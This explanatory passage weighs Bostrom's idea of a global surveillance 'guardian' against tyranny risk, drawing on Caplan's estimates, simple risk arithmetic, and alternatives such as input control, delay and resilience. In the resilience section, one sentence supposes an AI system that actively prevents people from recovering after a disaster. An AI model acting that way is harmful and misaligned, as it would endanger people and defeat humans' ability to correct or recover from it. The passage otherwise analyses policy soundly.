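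In support, he cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge government, which killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. States have therefore come closer to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population than any small group has. A world government might have prevented some of those deaths, since many came from wars between states, but it could also have carried out massacres with nobody to stop it.

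### Whether a world tyranny could last

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied how long such a regime might survive. The Soviet Union and Maoist China became much less brutal after their most tyrannical leaders died. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping allowed private farming in practice. Both regimes had been very secure while millions starved, so Caplan argues that failure did not force these changes. He attributes them to new leaders who were no longer willing to accept such suffering.

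Caplan thinks the most important reason for their change of heart was the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind its neighbours and might eventually lose a war to them. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without that risk.

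Caplan does not think better surveillance would make such a regime last much longer, because totalitarian states already controlled their populations without it. The threat to these states came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that could identify these sceptics or keep a dictator alive indefinitely. An AI guardian might be worse still, because it would not die and would need no successor.

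Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He offered these figures to make his view clear, not as measurements. On the website Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

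Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that there was at least a modest chance it would later become totalitarian, with no free country left to put pressure on it. He accepts that a small risk of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action, but he thinks people have often overestimated how intolerable their problems were.

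### Comparing the two risks

Suppose that over some period civilization has a 10 per cent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe without a guardian and a 2 per cent chance with one, and that a permanent tyranny would be just as bad. The guardian lowers the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, so it helps only if its own chance of leading to permanent tyranny is below about 8 per cent.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, the exact limit is

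(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the chance of catastrophe without a guardian and *b* is the chance with one.

| Catastrophe without a guardian | Catastrophe with a guardian | Highest chance of permanent failure at which the guardian still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without a guardian. At Caplan's figure of 25 per cent for the guardian's chance of failure, a guardian would do more harm than good in every row except the last. But his figure covers a very long period, and the chance of catastrophe without a guardian might also be higher over that time.

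The comparison changes if the two outcomes are not equally bad. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the guardian's tolerable failure rate is about 16 per cent, and if it is twice as bad, about 4 per cent. Caplan thinks that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. But a tyranny of 1,000 years, unlike extinction, might still end.

A permanent tyranny could also arise without anyone building a guardian. If the chance of that were 3 per cent, the limit in the 10 and 2 per cent case would rise from about 8 to 11 per cent, because only the extra risk from the guardian counts against building one. This is the strongest part of Bostrom's suggestion that a careful project might prevent a worse one.

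The guardian also has to avoid failure every year. Its total risk of failure over Goertzel's 200 years, a span few national constitutions have lasted, would stay below 8 per cent only if its yearly risk were no more than about one in 2,400.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. The 10 per cent depends on technologies that do not exist yet, and forecasters disagree widely even about AI. The 2 per cent depends on how well an unbuilt surveillance system would work against an unknown weapon. There is no record of how often world governments fail, because there has never been one, and the record of national governments may not apply because they had neighbours.

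A confident safety argument from the guardian's designers would not settle the matter either. Suppose they put the chance of failure at one in a million, but their argument had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the guardian had a 50 per cent chance of failing if the argument was flawed. The risk would then be about 5 per cent, more than half the risk allowed in the 10 and 2 per cent case.

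We know more about how a guardian might fail than about the danger it would guard against, though. Governments have captured, abused and killed their own people many times, but nobody has yet found a weapon that lets an ordinary person devastate civilization. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of the danger before accepting worldwide surveillance.

### Who would create it

A guardian created by consent would need agreement from nearly every government. Bostrom says that for the worst biological weapons, even one state without controls would be too many. If each of 193 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all would join would be only about 14 per cent. The real chance might be higher, because states influence each other and a large group of members could put pressure on the few that refused. But people want a guardian because they think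 governments cannot reliably cooperate on dangerous technology, and by December 2026 governments had not agreed on a single verifiable limit on AI training.

Defenders could reply that governments need to cooperate only once to create a guardian, but indefinitely to maintain restraint. This has some force, since governments do sometimes make large commitments after a shock, and Goertzel expects cooperation to become easier as leaders recognize the dangers. But founding a guardian would be a much larger step than signing a treaty, because governments would be giving up the power to leave. States that could agree on that could probably also agree on narrower controls, and would lose less if those turned out to be a mistake.

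The alternative is to establish surveillance by force. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, one dominant superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. Goertzel also mentions that somebody could install a nanny without asking permission. A rival with nuclear weapons might attack before the guardian was ready, so the attempt could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. The builder would also need a long lead, and Caplan considers it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on a breakthrough long enough to subdue the world. Open-weight AI models have usually followed closed ones within a year, which gives his view some support.

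A guardian might also emerge without a single decision to create one. Caplan thinks trading blocs could grow into political unions, as in Europe, and merge over centuries. Bostrom thinks people might accept more and more monitoring because it is convenient, until the last step to full surveillance is small. This route avoids a war, but nobody would have designed safeguards for the resulting power.

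### Controlling scarce inputs

Narrower measures try to remove one of the argument's premises for one technology at a time. The most established is to control materials or equipment that are hard to get, such as plutonium. In biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Inspectors would then have to watch only those companies instead of everyone who might misuse a machine.

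Existing controls have gaps. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous microbes have had to check employees with access to them. Bostrom notes that other countries have looser rules, so a bad actor can go there instead, and that the rules focus on samples even though information and techniques are becoming more important. Input control also fails completely if the ingredients are everywhere, like glass and batteries, or if the dangerous thing is a file that people can copy.

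### Defence first, and delay

Another approach is to develop defences before the weapons they are meant to stop. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. Research funders could favour mainly protective work, such as outbreak monitoring and better air filters, and discourage work that makes weapons easier to build. A single funder can make these choices without a world government.

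It is hard to know which technologies to ban. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of research into cheaper vaccine manufacturing, which might also make pathogens easier to produce. Tabarrok therefore prefers speeding up useful technologies to banning dangerous ones, because a badly aimed ban may also delay the technologies that would protect us. His advice is sensible where the danger is unclear, but less convincing for the laser enrichment of uranium, where the harm is obvious and the benefit is slightly cheaper electricity.

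Delaying a dangerous invention can help even if someone eventually makes it. In the earlier example of a danger that arrives 20 years before its antidote, delaying only the danger by five years raises the chance of surviving the gap from 36 to 46 per cent. Scientists sometimes say that holding back is pointless because somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that if a scientist's work made no difference to when the discovery happened, it would be a waste of money and should stop for that reason.

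Neither approach works against a weapon that permanently outpaces every defence. A delay then only postpones the disaster, although many people would still think that worthwhile.

### Making failures recoverable

Resilience is meant to let people survive an attack that gets past their defences, repair the damage and learn from it, which weakens the argument's first premise. With a 1 per cent chance of failure in each of 100 trials, civilization has a 37 per cent chance of survival if every failure is unrecoverable. If stockpiles, spare power supplies and quick vaccines mean that only one failure in ten is unrecoverable, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, even though failures happen just as often. Each recoverable failure would also give people a chance to lower the failure rate.

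Some of this protection works without universal cooperation. If each infected person would normally infect three others, a country's epidemic would still grow if it cut transmission by half, but would die out if it cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Better air filters and masks would help a country do that even if other countries did nothing and nobody had identified the attacker. Large stocks of food likewise protect a country's own people. That makes resilience especially useful against small groups.

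Resilience would do much less against an AI system that actively prevented people from recovering, or a war in which one side kept attacking. It can also make people careless if they come to believe that every disaster is survivable. But it helps against tyranny as well as weapons, because a government that captures one country does not gain control of the others if many independent countries maintain their own food and energy supplies and defences.

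Combining the narrower measures could in principle do as much as a guardian. If input control, delay and better defences each halved a 10 per cent risk independently, the remaining risk would be 1.25 per cent, lower than the 2 per cent assumed for the guardian. But they would probably not be independent, because a weapon made from ordinary materials and impossible to defend against would defeat all three. Bostrom thinks only fundamental changes in policing and global governance might be enough in that case. He still recommends that anyone trying to make the world safer begin with partial measures. A government can also repeal those if they turn out to be mistaken.
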